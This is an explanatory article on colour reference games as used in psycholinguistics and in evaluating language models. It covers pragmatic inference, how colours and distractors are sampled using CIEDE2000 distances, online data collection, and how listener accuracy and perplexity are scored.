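# Colour reference games: how they are designed, played and scored, and what they show about meaning in context

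## What a colour reference game is

In a colour reference game, two players look at the same small set of colours. One player, the speaker, knows which colour the other has to choose and describes it. The other, the listener, reads or hears the description and picks a colour. The pair succeeds if the listener picks the right one. Psychologists and linguists use the game to study how people choose and understand descriptions, and computer scientists use it to test programs that produce or interpret language.

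A word that singles out a colour in one set may not do so in another, so a player may need different names for the same colour in different rounds. Because the experimenter controls every colour on the screen, they can measure how much the choice of name depends on the colour itself and how much on the other colours shown.

### One round

For *Colors in Context*, Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues (2017) paired strangers over the web and recorded tens of thousands of rounds. Potts (2020), a co-author of that study, reproduces one round in a teaching notebook. The speaker and listener see the same three colour patches, but only the speaker sees a black box around the leftmost one. The speaker types "The darker blue one" into a chat window. The listener reads the message and clicks on a patch, and the pair moves on to the next round.

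The target is the colour the speaker must get the listener to choose, and the other candidates are distractors. Together, the target and distractors make up the context of the round. In this example, the target has a hue of 226 degrees on a 360-degree colour wheel, where blue is near 240. The distractors have hues of 248 and 283 degrees. One distractor is therefore about as close to plain blue as the target is, so "blue" alone would probably not have been enough to identify the target. This is presumably why the speaker added "darker".

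The program shuffles the patches separately for each player, so a description like "the one on the left" doesn't help the listener. The speaker can write anything and send more than one message (in another round the speaker sent "Medium pink" and then "the medium dark one"), and the listener can reply. With three patches, a listener who guesses at random will be right a third of the time, so a single correct click is weak evidence that the listener understood the message, and researchers need to look at results over many rounds.

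### What the words mean and what the speaker means

Most of the theory behind the game goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988). Grice distinguished the literal meaning of a sentence, which is what it means in general, from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Paul Grice*, 2005). The speaker often means more than the sentence literally does, and the listener has to work out the rest. Linguists call this pragmatic inference.

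The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives an example in which Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers that she has to work. Her answer doesn't mention the party, but Alan understands that she is not going, because he assumes she is answering his question. Grice called what Barb conveys this way an implicature.

Grice's 1961 paper "The Causal Theory of Perception" introduced the idea of conversational implicature, and one of its examples is about colour. Someone who says "It looks to me as if I see something red" usually gives the impression that there is some doubt about the matter. J. L. Austin, a fellow philosopher at Oxford, held that people could use such a sentence correctly only when there was a reason for doubt. Grice replied that the speaker can deny that there is any such reason without contradiction, so the doubt is something people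 commonly convey with the sentence, not part of its meaning. Checking whether a speaker can take back the extra message is still a standard way to tell an implicature from literal meaning.

Grice explained how a listener gets from the words to the extra message by proposing that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate. Under his cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the talk requires at that point. The principle includes more specific maxims, such as being truthful and being relevant. The maxim of quantity, which matters most for colour games, is that speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. A listener who trusts the speaker to follow these rules can learn from what the speaker left out, because a speaker who could have given a more informative description but didn't probably had a reason.

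In ordinary life that trust is often misplaced. A defendant who answers a prosecutor's question with "I took my mother to the hospital that day" may be hoping that the jury draws a false conclusion, and critics of Grice have objected that it is naive to assume people are purely cooperative when they talk. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the game, because the rules give both players the same goal and both know they share it. Grice's account applies best under those two conditions. Findings from the game therefore concern cooperative talk, and extending them to bargaining or cross-examination would require further evidence.

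A second objection to Grice's theory does apply to the game. Listeners who hear "Some athletes smoke" commonly conclude that not all athletes do, because a speaker who could have said "all" would have said it. The same argument applies equally to "several", yet hardly anyone takes "some" to mean "not several". Grice's principles do not settle which unsaid alternatives count. A speaker who types "blue" could likewise have typed "navy", "light blue", "the bluest one" or many longer phrases. The game limits the possible meanings to the patches on the screen but does not limit the possible words, so anyone modelling the listener has to decide what else the speaker might have said.

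### Four contexts

Monroe and colleagues open their paper with four rounds from their recordings, and these rounds are a good test of how well a listener can identify the intended colour from literal meaning alone.

In the first, the speaker used the word "darker". A comparative needs something to compare with, so calling the target "the darker blue" presupposes that the context holds another, lighter blue. The listener therefore has to look at the other patches just to find out what the word applies to. This dependence on context comes from the grammar of the word, and the listener needs no theory about the speaker's motives to handle it.

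The second and third rounds have the same target but different distractors, and the speakers called the target by two different basic colour terms, which are short, common words such as "red" and "green". One of them called it "blue". Both speakers may have been right, because colour categories shade into each other and a patch near a border can go by either name. The more useful name depends on the distractors. If one of them is a better example of the first word, the second word is safer. So no fixed table can give the right name for a colour like this one in every round, and a program that learned such a table would get one of these two rounds wrong.

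In the fourth, two of the three patches are shades of blue, and the speaker typed "blue" anyway. If "blue" is simply true or false of a colour, the listener can only guess between those two. Monroe and colleagues give two reasons why the message is still sensible. The speaker and listener each assume that the other finds the target a more typical blue. They also assume that a speaker would have preferred another word, such as "teal" or "cyan", for the other blue patch.

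It is easy to run these two reasons together, and they ask quite different things of the listener. To use the first, the listener needs only a sense of degree: "blue" fits this patch well and that patch less well, so choose this one. A listener who stops there is a literal listener, one who weighs how well the words fit each candidate and does not think about the speaker. To use the second, the listener has to ask what the speaker would have typed if the other patch had been the target. A listener who does this is a pragmatic listener. (A family of probabilistic models called Rational Speech Acts turns the question into arithmetic.)

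Both kinds of listener would choose the same patch here, so the fourth context shows successful communication with an ambiguous word but doesn't by itself prove that either player reasoned about the other. To tell the two kinds of listener apart, an experimenter needs rounds in which they would choose different patches. For instance, the target could be a slightly worse example of blue than its neighbour, while the neighbour has a good name of its own. On hearing "blue", the literal listener picks the neighbour, but the pragmatic listener may still pick the target.

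### Why colour, and what it leaves out

Colours suit this game because the difference between two of them can be measured. Some researchers use other kinds of picture, but there is no obvious measure of how alike two dogs look in photographs, for example. Three coordinates specify a colour patch on a screen, and formulas fitted to human vision convert two sets of coordinates into a colour distance, usually written Delta E. An experimenter can therefore choose a distractor that people can barely tell from the target, or one that nobody could confuse with it, and have a computer generate thousands of such contexts.

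Colour words also suit these games. Every adult speaker of English knows "blue" and "green", but there is no agreed line between them. *Learning to Generate Compositional Color Descriptions* (2016), a paper on programs that name colours, treats the basic terms as building blocks in a continuous space of meanings. When no basic term fits, people combine terms ("greenish blue") or make a comparison, as in the paper's example, "the color of the rust on my aunt's old Chevrolet". Few other areas of vocabulary give experimenters a small set of well-known words with vague boundaries for describing things that can be specified exactly.

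Colour reference games leave out much of language. A patch of colour has no parts or purpose and does nothing, so players have little use for verbs and no events to describe. Their descriptions are also short. Potts counts 13,890 rounds with a description of exactly two words, out of 46,994 in the Stanford recordings. Good performance on such phrases doesn't show that a model can follow a paragraph.

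Players still use varied language in colour reference games. In earlier collections of colour names, people had mostly labelled one colour at a time. When Monroe and colleagues showed colours in context and gave the speaker a listener, players also used negations, comparatives, superlatives, metaphors and appeals to shared associations. To understand one player's description, "drab green not the bluer one", the listener has to combine an adjective, a colour term, a negation and a comparison.

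### The older tasks behind the game

The design is about half a century older than the web version. Asher (1978), in *Referential Communication*, reviewed experiments in which a speaker tries to make sure a listener can identify one thing among others the listener might mistake for it. Asher names two obstacles to studying this by watching people talk. An observer usually cannot tell exactly what a speaker intends to communicate, and cannot tell how much the listener has understood. The psychologist Jean Piaget complained in 1926 that children have a hundred and one ways of pretending to understand.

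Piaget and later researchers therefore told the speaker what to communicate and made the listener respond visibly, such as by choosing an object. In the colour game, the black box likewise shows the speaker which colour to communicate, and the click is the listener's visible response. Piaget foresaw the criticism that this procedure is far removed from everyday life, where nobody tells people what to say, and could only reply that he had found no other way. His reply still seems fair, because the experimenter knows the right answer only by having chosen it.

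In the 1960s several groups built tasks on this plan. Rosenberg and Cohen gave both players pairs of words, underlined one word of each pair for the speaker, and allowed a single-word clue. Glucksberg, Krauss and Weisberg had the listener put highly unusual shapes in order from the speaker's descriptions. Similar experiments used colour chips in 1967, to study the effect of neighbouring colours, and again in 1968. In the 1968 experiment, which Asher describes, adults named colours one at a time. Half believed they were writing for their own later use, and half for another person. Those who wrote for another person produced longer messages and used more common words, and their messages were more helpful to other people trying to find the colours. Speakers evidently fit a description to its reader as well as to the colour.

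In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) adapted the task in a way that matters for interpreting the colour data. Two students sat on either side of an opaque screen, each with the same twelve abstract figures, and talked freely until the listener had arranged the figures in the speaker's order. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that the two players produce a description together. In conversation, speakers correct themselves halfway, offer a phrase with a questioning tone and wait for a "yeah", or let the listener supply the missing noun. They contrast this with what they call a literary model of reference, in which the speaker issues a finished phrase as if to a distant reader.

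The web game allows such exchanges because both players can type, but much of the later modelling leaves them out. Monroe and colleagues removed the listeners' messages before they trained their programs and joined the speaker's messages in each round into one string. Potts's notebook treats the recordings as independent games between anonymous players. These simplifications are reasonable when most rounds contain a single message, but they mean that the models' results describe something rather close to the literary model, however the recorded players interacted.

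### With a shared language and without one

In the games described so far, both players already shared a language, so the games test how they use words whose meanings they largely agree on.

In some games, the players cannot use words they already share. The speaker still has a target that the listener must find, but the pair must invent signals and agree on what each one means. A convention is a pairing of signal and meaning that players come to share through use. Players mostly guess in the early rounds, and the main question is whether, and how, their guesses settle into a code.

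Artificial players can take part in either kind of game. Some learn from recordings of people. Monroe and colleagues trained programs on human descriptions, then scored them on the same choice among three patches that the human listeners had faced, so the results can be compared directly. Other artificial players start with no colour words. An online demonstration that accompanies *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* runs ten simulated agents through 1,000 interactions, each with two to five colours on display. In the first interaction, the speaking agent sees two colours but has no category to tell them apart, so the program creates one for it at exactly the coordinates of the target. The agent has to acquire the concept as well as the word, whereas a human player, even one barred from speaking, has already spent a lifetime seeing and sorting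 colours.

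## Choosing the target and the distractors

The difficulty of a round depends largely on how far apart its colours are. Two common formulas for measuring that distance can give results that differ by a factor of three.

### RGB, HSV and CIELAB

A screen makes colours by mixing red, green and blue light. RGB coordinates give the amount of each, usually from 0 to 255. They suit machines better than people. The CSS Working Group, which writes the style standard for web pages, points out that it is hard to tell from an RGB triple how to get a lighter version of the same hue. HSV rearranges the same information into hue (an angle on the colour wheel), saturation (roughly, distance from grey) and value (roughly, brightness). Monroe and colleagues switched to HSV to plot how their trained listener interpreted "drab green not the bluer one", because in HSV "drab" means low saturation and "green"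 means a hue near 120 degrees.

Distances in RGB and HSV are poor measures of how different two colours look. Pure green and pure blue are both 255 units from black in RGB, and both have the maximum value in HSV, yet green looks far lighter. Greys are slightly off too. W3C (2021), the web standards body, calculates that the RGB mixture halfway between black and white has a lightness of 53.4, rather than 50, on a perceptual scale from 0 to 100. Hue angles in HSV are worse. Two blues 30 degrees apart can look much alike, while a yellow and a yellow-green 30 degrees apart look quite different. In a system with more even visual spacing, the CSS Working Group puts the blues about 6 degrees apart and the other pair about 36.

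Equal distances in the older colour coordinates of the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) did not correspond to equally visible differences (CIE, *Colorimetry-Part 6*, 2014), so the CIE standardised CIELAB, in which they correspond more closely. In CIELAB, L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. Pure green, which looks lighter than pure blue, has an L* of about 88, compared with about 32 for blue. Greys have a* and b* near zero, and a colour's distance from grey, √(a*² + b*²), is its chroma, or vividness.

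### Delta E 76 and CIEDE2000

The simplest colour distance is the straight line between two points in CIELAB, written ΔE76:

ΔE76 = √(ΔL*² + Δa*² + Δb*²)

One light brown has the coordinates (60, 20, 30). The colour (60, 23, 34) differs from it by 3 in a* and 4 in b*, so it is √(9 + 16) = 5 units away. The colour (60, 32, 46) differs from it by 12 in a* and 16 in b*, so it is √(144 + 256) = 20 units away.

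CIELAB is still uneven, and in 2001 the CIE published a more elaborate formula, CIEDE2000, to correct for this. Sharma, Wu and Dalal (2005), in *The CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formula*, set out the calculation. It splits the difference between two colours into lightness, chroma and hue, and divides each part by a weight before combining them. With its adjustable constants left at 1, the formula is:

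ΔE00 = √[(ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T (ΔC′/S_C)(ΔH′/S_H)]

The chroma weight, S_C, matters most in this example. It equals 1 plus 0.045 times the average chroma of the two colours, so a given step in chroma counts for less between vivid colours than between dull ones. S_L likewise shrinks lightness differences between very dark or very light colours. The correction R_T has much effect only among blues.

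Both steps in the example move almost directly away from grey, so they change almost only chroma. For (60, 23, 34), the chroma difference is 5.01 and S_C is 2.74. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.83, and a small hue difference raises the total to 1.84. For (60, 32, 46), the chroma difference is 20.0, S_C is 3.07, and the total is 6.54.

Near grey, CIEDE2000 instead increases red-green differences by stretching the a* axis by up to half. In one of Sharma and colleagues' test pairs for checking software, a faint pink and a faint green are 4.98 units apart by ΔE76 and 7.18 by CIEDE2000.

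| Pair of CIELAB colours | ΔE76 | CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|
| (60, 20, 30) and (60, 23, 34) | 5.00 | 1.84 |
| (60, 20, 30) and (60, 32, 46) | 20.00 | 6.54 |
| (50, 2.49, 0) and (50, −2.49, 0) | 4.98 | 7.18 |

So "a distance of 5" means little unless you know the formula. *ColorRef* (Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues, 2026) runs a game in which a language model guesses a colour and revises its guess after feedback. It measures error by ΔE76 and counts a final guess within 5 units of the target as a success, so (60, 23, 34) would count as a success for the target (60, 20, 30). Monroe and colleagues would never have shown these two colours together, because they required any two colours in a round to be more than 5 units apart by CIEDE2000.

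Papers that reuse a dataset can easily misreport its distance formula. *Learning from omission* (McDowell and Goodman, 2019) reuses the recordings of Monroe and colleagues and describes the distances as distances in RGB space, but only the colours came from RGB. The software also needs checking, because Sharma and colleagues found that several published implementations of CIEDE2000, some from reputable sources, gave the right answers on the official examples and wrong ones elsewhere.

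A further problem with using either formula for a threshold as large as 20 is that both were developed from experiments on small differences, typically under 5 units, as Abasi, Amani Tehran and Fairchild point out in *Distance metrics for very large color differences*. In their example, two colours equal in lightness are 39.28 units apart by ΔE76 and 28.35 by CIEDE2000. Making one of them 11 units lighter raises these distances only to 40.80 and 29.74, although the new pair looks clearly more different. In their experiment with 17 observers, adding the lightness difference to the straight-line distance in a* and b* predicted perceived difference better. In the example, this sum rises from 39.28 to 50.28. However, an earlier study recommended CIEDE2000 for large differences too, so colour scientists do not agree on this. For a colour game, it seems safest to treat 20 as a rough way of sorting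 rounds, because two rounds just above the threshold may differ quite a lot in difficulty, particularly if the colours differ in lightness in one and in hue in the other.

### Drawing the colours at random

Monroe and colleagues generated their rounds by rejection sampling, which means drawing at random and throwing away whatever does not fit. The procedure comes down to these steps:

1. Choose a condition (far, split or close). Each supplies a third of the rounds, in random order.
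2. Draw three colours from RGB, with every triple of coordinates equally likely.
3. Compute the CIEDE2000 distance for each of the three pairs, and reject the set unless every distance is above the floor of 5.
4. Compare the distances with the threshold of 20. In a far round all three exceed it. In a close round all three fall below it. In a split round the target is within 20 of one distractor and more than 20 from the other.
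5. If the set doesn't fit the chosen condition, draw again.

After exclusions, this left 15,782 far, 15,693 split and 15,519 close rounds.

The definition of a split round doesn't specify how far apart the two distractors are, so the three colours could lie in a chain, with the middle one close to both of the others. *Generating Bilingual Pragmatic Color References* (Monroe, Hu and colleagues, 2018), which presents data from a Chinese version of the game, rules out such chains by requiring the odd distractor to be at least 20 from both other colours.

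None of the three conditions includes rounds with two similar distractors and a target unlike either of them, such as a red target with two greens. In all three, whenever any two colours are similar, the target is similar to at least one distractor. The missing rounds would help to show whether speakers react to similar colours anywhere on the screen or only to colours similar to the target.

### What far, split and close rounds can test

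Far rounds test whether the players share ordinary colour words. The speaker can usually name the target as if it stood alone, and a listener who relies on a fixed table of colour names will usually find it, so success does not show that either player is sensitive to context. Far rounds are still a useful baseline, because a player who fails them has a problem with vocabulary or perception that would also affect the harder rounds.

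In split rounds the speaker has to separate the target from one neighbour, so these rounds test whether a player notices that neighbour and finds how it differs from the target. They don't show whether the player has considered the whole context, because attending to the nearest distractor is often enough. Guessing also succeeds more often than the number of colours suggests, because a listener who understands only that the target is "some kind of blue" can usually rule out the far distractor and be right half the time.

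In close rounds, the three colours are similar enough that they may all share a name. These rounds most require the speaker to be specific and the listener to use the whole description. When a pair of players fails, the listener may not have seen the difference between the colours, the speaker may have had no words for it, or the two may have understood the same words differently. An experimenter needs another measurement, such as a matching task without language, to tell these explanations apart.

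None of the conditions is designed to distinguish literal listeners from pragmatic ones. Whether the two would pick different patches depends on the distractors' names as well as the distances between the colours, so random sampling produces rounds that distinguish them only by chance.

The hard cut at 20 also discards information, since it separates a nearest distractor at 19 from one at 21, which are practically the same. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three conditions but analyses naming against a graded measure, the distance from the target to the hardest distractor.

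### How many distractors, and who picks them

With one distractor, there can be no split round, and a player who guesses at random is right half the time. Two distractors are about the fewest that allow a contrast between one close competitor and two. With three, the guessing rate drops to a quarter, but there are six distances between colours to control instead of three, and many more patterns of near and far. Players can also get used to a fixed number of distractors. *The division of labor in communication* (2018), a study of games with coloured shapes in which curtains hid some objects from the speaker, varied the number of filler distractors from two to four so that speakers could not learn a pattern.

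The other choice is between random and hand-picked colours. *Towards a Flexible Semantics* (Baumgaertner, Fernández and Stone, 2012) used 12 handmade scenes of four squares. Two of the four target colours had basic names in the paper's list (brown and magenta) and two did not (rose and sea blue), and each target appeared at least once without a close competitor. Because the same target appears with different distractors, a change in its description must be due to the distractors or to chance. Random sampling hardly ever repeats a target exactly, so an analyst of the Stanford recordings has to make that comparison statistically. However, results from four hand-picked targets may not hold for other colours, and whoever picks the colours may unwittingly choose ones that suit the hypothesis.

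A basic colour such as brown gives the experimenter a stable default name, so departures from it are easy to spot. When no competitor was near, 72% of the people describing the brown square in one scene wrote "brown", but only 30% of those describing a rose square wrote "pink", the most common word for it. Hard-to-name targets like rose show how players cope without a default name, but two speakers may then differ for reasons unrelated to the distractors.

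An overall score is easy to interpret when each condition has an equal share of the rounds, but later filtering can undo that balance. Zhang and colleagues kept only the successful rounds in which the speaker had used a single word. That left 9,309 far, 3,886 split and 2,239 close rounds, or about 59% of the original far rounds and only 14% of the close ones. In the full data, human listeners were right in 97% of far rounds, 90% of split rounds and 83% of close rounds, an average of 90%. With the filtered mix of conditions, those same accuracy rates would average 93%. Scores from differently filtered versions of the data can therefore be compared only within each condition.

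### From patches to grids

McDowell and Goodman replaced each patch with a three-by-three grid of colours. Each round has three grids, one of which is the target. For each grid position, the program samples three colours by the far, split or close rule, and the number of positions at which the grids differ varies from one to nine. The recordings cover 10,666 rounds from 197 games.

They wanted targets that take longer to describe. "Left dark blue" has many shorter alternatives, such as "dark blue" and "left dark", and they expected that more such alternatives would help a program that reasons about what the speaker left out. Speakers did give longer descriptions of grids. The three most common were "top left blue", "purple top left" and "purple top right", compared with "blue", "purple" and "green" for single patches.

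People found grids easier than patches, choosing correctly in about 93% of rounds compared with 90%. McDowell and Goodman suggest that a grid gives the speaker more properties to mention. If one cell is hard to describe, the speaker can often use another, so a close grid round is a weaker test of fine colour distinctions than a close patch round. Grids also bring in spatial language, and a listener can fail by confusing a position inside a grid with the position of a grid on the screen. This may partly explain why the open-weight multimodal models that Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution Tasks* did worse on grids than on patches.

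### Signs of a badly chosen set

The easiest problem to see is scores at ceiling, where listeners always succeed and researchers can't tell which description was better. Baumgaertner and colleagues gave a second group of people the descriptions from their first experiment. In scenes without a close competitor, every listener found the target, whether the description was common or rare. Success fell noticeably, to 78%, only when a competitor was present and the description was a rare one for a non-basic colour. They defined competitors as colours within 125 units of the target in RGB, but thought this measure might be too crude and planned to move to CIELAB.

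At the other extreme, players may be unable to tell the patches apart, and accuracy then falls towards chance however much the speaker writes. The floor of 5 is meant to prevent this. It is better understood as a safety margin than as the just noticeable difference, the term used in *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), which applies the same sampling rule to artificial players. Observers in colour experiments routinely judge smaller differences. Some margin is sensible for web games, because the experimenter knows the coordinates sent to the player's screen but not the light it emits.

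A less visible fault is that close rounds may contain colours that are harder to name in any context, so a longer description could result from either the similarity of the colours or the difficulty of naming them. Rejection sampling can cause this by itself. A random triple is most likely to pass the test for a close round in parts of RGB where large changes in the numbers make little visible difference, so close rounds will over-represent those parts and have different targets from far rounds. Asking people to name each target on its own would expose the problem.

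*Semantic Discriminability for Visual Communication* (2020), a study of how people match colours to fruits, shows one way to break the link between similarity in association and similarity in appearance. In the first experiment, the colours that people associated with watermelon lay close together in CIELAB. For the second, the experimenters chose watermelon colours from both sides of the mango colours, so that the colours most alike in association were the farthest apart in appearance. A colour game could break the link between distance and ease of naming in the same way.

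Uniform sampling from RGB also gives uneven coverage of the colours people see and name. Each sixth of the HSV wheel gets an equal share of the draws, but equal slices of the wheel differ in visual variety, as the pairs of blues and yellows showed. Dark colours are scarce, because only one draw in eight has all three coordinates in the lower half of the scale. Near-greys are scarcer, because all three coordinates are within a tenth of the scale of one another in fewer than 3 draws in 100. This unevenness is presumably part of why "blue", "purple" and "green" top the list of patch descriptions, though broad words would be common under any sampling. In the data that Zhang and colleagues used, a colour term occurred 328 times on average and the most frequent one 2,585 times. A program trained on such data has few examples of rare terms to learn from.

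Drawing evenly from CIELAB would help, but many of the points would have to be discarded because no screen can display them. Another option is to decide in advance where the colours should cluster. *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (2023) drew colours from three bell-shaped clusters in CIELUV, a colour space related to CIELAB, and used one set that was easy to sort into categories and one that was hard. This suits games about forming categories, but colours between the clusters will rarely appear. Whatever the method, plotting the sampled targets in CIELAB before anyone plays is worthwhile because it can reveal gaps. *NeLLCom-Lex* left greyish colours out of its sampling, and Zhang and colleagues had to put them back because the gap might have limited how well the artificial players handled pale shades.

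## Running the game with people and scoring the listener

After choosing the colours, the experimenter has to decide what the players can see, say and find out. These rules affect how much we can learn about the description from a correct click.

### The rules of a round

In the standard game, both players see the same colours and know that they do. Some experimenters hide this shared view to measure how much a pair's code depends on it.

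When the program shuffles the three patches separately for each player, the target lands in the same place on both screens a third of the time, so "the left one" works only as often as guessing. Telling players about the shuffling keeps some of them from wasting their first rounds finding out.

The next choice is between a single message and free chat. A one-message rule gives the analyst one description for every click. Free chat lets the players repair misunderstandings, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs consider a normal part of referring, so banning it removes some of what the experimenter may want to study. But free chat can also make accuracy useless as a measure. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, released conversations in which ten pairs of students matched pictures of dogs and baskets over an audio link. The pairs could talk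 until they were satisfied, and every pair matched every picture correctly in every round. They improved only by using less effort, as word counts fell by about half between the first round and the second.

One compromise between the two is to limit the listener's replies. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, used transcripts of games with abstract shapes, and in some of those games listeners could reply only with one of four emoji. The speaker got a reaction but still supplied all the words describing the target.

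Letting players word their own descriptions shows what people actually say, but many descriptions turn up only once, so nobody can estimate how likely a speaker was to choose them. Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *Shades of confusion*, avoided this problem by reversing the game and having players use colour chips as signals for concepts such as "lemon" and "fairness". To measure people's associations beforehand, they asked each person to choose from the same 88 chips twice for every word, then counted the choices. Limiting players to a fixed list of colour words would make counting just as easy in the ordinary game, but they could no longer produce a phrase like "not the bluer one".

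Feedback affects speakers as well as listeners. Earlier experiments cited in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019) found that in repeated games with the same objects, speakers shorten their descriptions only if they get evidence that the listener understands. Practice alone therefore doesn't explain the shortening, and an experimenter studying how a pair builds a convention needs to give feedback. Withholding it makes each round depend less on earlier ones, which might be better for sampling ordinary colour vocabulary.

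The speaker and listener can keep their roles or swap them. *Studying mandarin tone sandhi in interaction* used an online matching task with spoken phrases, in which the players swapped roles after every block of 24 trials. Swapping yields descriptions from twice as many people, and each player learns what the other's job is like. But a speaker who has just been the listener may reuse the partner's words. With fixed roles, the experimenter gets a long run of descriptions from one person and can separate that person's habits from the effects of the colours.

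A flat fee rewards players for finishing quickly. For the Chinese version of the colour game, Monroe and colleagues paid $2.00 for a game of 50 rounds plus one cent for each target the listener found, so the bonus could make up at most a fifth of the total. Some players skipped through rounds by sending duplicate messages, so the experimenters discarded every game with 25 or more duplicates. Boyce and colleagues paid the people who read their transcripts $10 an hour plus five cents per correct answer, which gave them a much stronger reason to read carefully.

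Experimenters often change several of these rules at once, which makes it hard to tell which matters most. The games that Boyce and colleagues studied included a "thick" version with free text, a fixed speaker and full feedback, and a "thin" version with emoji, rotating speakers and limited feedback. A difference between the two could come from any of the three rules.

### The Stanford recordings

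Monroe and colleagues recruited 967 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and ran 1,059 games of 50 rounds each. The software, from Hawkins (2015), *Conducting real-time multiplayer experiments on the web*, paired people as they arrived and randomly assigned the two roles, which players kept for the whole game.

The researchers then removed incomplete games, and games in which a player reported being confused by the instructions or not being a native English speaker. They also removed 627 messages that were more than four standard deviations above the average length, a limit of about 14 words. Many of these were remarks about the game rather than descriptions. That left 948 games, with 46,994 rounds and 53,365 messages from speakers.

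The players sent just one message in 90% of rounds, though more than half of the pairs had at least one two-way exchange.

The many rounds came from comparatively few people. The 1,059 games had 2,118 places to fill, and about three quarters of the participants played only once. If that proportion holds for all 967 participants, the remaining quarter filled about two thirds of the places, playing nearly six games each. Monroe and colleagues kept each pair's rounds together when they split the data for training and testing their programs, but someone who played with several partners could still appear in both parts. A program might then do well partly because it had been trained on that person's favourite words.

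### Screens and colour vision

A laboratory colour experiment can use one calibrated screen under constant lighting, but an online one has to rely on whatever screens the players own.

Murthy and colleagues required participants to use a desktop or laptop computer, and asked them to set the screen to its default brightness and colour temperature and turn off programs that tint the display in the evening. In a pre-test, participants had to pick suitable swatches for words like "blue" and "red", and similar checks later in the experiment caught those who had stopped paying attention. Participants also looked at three Ishihara plates, patterns of coloured dots containing a number that people with certain colour vision deficiencies can't read.

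They excluded 65 of the 733 people they recruited (about 9%) because of their answers on the plates. Only answers that suggested severe colour-blindness or inattention led to exclusion, so people with milder deficiencies stayed in. The problem is bigger in a two-player game, because either player can spoil a round. If 9% of players would fail such a test, about 17% of randomly formed pairs would include at least one of them. Monroe and colleagues report no check of colour vision or screens for their recordings, so some of their pairs probably included a player who could not see certain colour differences.

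These checks catch only large faults. Someone can pick a reasonable "red" on a screen that shifts every colour by several units of colour distance. A shift that size can matter when two patches are only slightly more than 5 units apart. It matters most if the two players' screens shift colours in different directions, because the speaker may then accurately describe a difference that the listener's screen doesn't show.

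*Conducting perception research over the internet* (2015), a review of the method, lists other things that the experimenter can't control, including what participants do when nobody is watching. Participants are also experienced. In one survey the review cites, the median Mechanical Turk worker had taken part in about 300 academic studies, 20 of them in the previous week. The review argues that large and varied samples can more than make up for the lack of control. That seems right for random noise, which averages out, but less convincing for comparisons between far and close rounds. A poor screen hardly affects a choice between red and green but may ruin a choice between two greys, and more participants won't remove that bias. Combining online studies with a smaller one in the laboratory, as the review also suggests, would at least show how large the bias is.

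### How often people succeed

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of rounds in which the listener clicks on the target. Human listeners in the Stanford recordings scored about 97% in far rounds, 90% in split rounds and 83% in close rounds.

The raw figures exaggerate the difference between split and close rounds. If we assume that a listener either knows the answer or guesses, a guess in a close round is right a third of the time, so an accuracy of 83.3% (Junker and colleagues' more exact figure) means the listener knew the answer about 75% of the time. In a split round, a guess is usually between only two patches, so an accuracy of 89.7% means the listener knew it about 79% of the time. Wrong clicks are about 60% more common in close rounds than in split ones, but on this estimate uncertainty is only about 20% more common. The calculation is crude because real listeners have partial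 knowledge, but it shows why comparisons between conditions have to account for guessing.

The human score also varies with the sample. Monroe and colleagues set aside two thirds of the recordings to evaluate their programs, and human accuracy was 90.40% in one of these thirds and 91.08% in the other. A program that beats the human score by half a point on one of them isn't clearly better than people at the game.

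### Perplexity

Accuracy ignores confidence. A program usually gives each patch a probability, and accuracy counts it as right if the target has the highest one, whether that is 0.4 or 0.99. Perplexity uses the probabilities themselves. If the listener gives the target probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ over n rounds, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a listener gives the target probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three rounds, the product is 0.162, and the perplexity is 1 divided by the cube root of 0.162, or about 1.83. A listener who always gives each of three patches a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3, and a perfect listener has a perplexity of 1. So a score of 1.83 means roughly that the listener was as uncertain on average as someone guessing between slightly fewer than two patches.

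The accuracy in this example is two out of three, because when the target gets 0.3, one of the other patches must get at least 0.35. A listener that gives the target 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 has the same accuracy, but its perplexity is 4.67, which is worse than guessing. Confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply, and a single probability of zero makes it infinite. The two scores can rank programs in opposite orders. Of two of Monroe and colleagues' networks, the less accurate one had the lower perplexity.

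People have no perplexity score in these comparisons, because a click doesn't show how sure the listener was. An experimenter could give the same message to many listeners and use the share who choose the target as a probability. Three listeners would be far too few, since all three will sometimes be wrong.

Some papers report a different perplexity, which measures how well a program predicts the speaker's words. It depends on which words the program knows, and this can make it meaningless. In their work on the Chinese game, Monroe and colleagues point out that an untrained program can get a perfect score of 1 if it treats every word as "unknown" and predicts "unknown" every time. Perplexity over the patches doesn't have this problem, because every program chooses from the same patches.

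### Finding out why a round failed

An experimenter who can bring the players back, or recruit new ones, can test for five possible causes of a wrong click:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Show the listener the target by itself, then ask them to find it among the three patches | The listener picks the wrong patch |
| Vocabulary | Ask each player separately how well the words fit each patch | The players' ratings differ |
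| Uninformative message | Give the same message and patches to several new listeners | The new listeners also disagree |
| Poor inference | Use the vocabulary test and new listeners, then repeat the round | The ratings match and new listeners find the target, but this listener makes the same mistake again |
| Slip | Repeat the round later with the same listener | The listener now picks the target |

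In online games, a difference between the players' screens can look like a difference in vocabulary. The listener can pass the perception test on their own screen and still disagree with the speaker about which patch is "greenish" because the two screens show the colours differently. Testing both players on the same screen would separate the two explanations, but that is rarely practical over the web.

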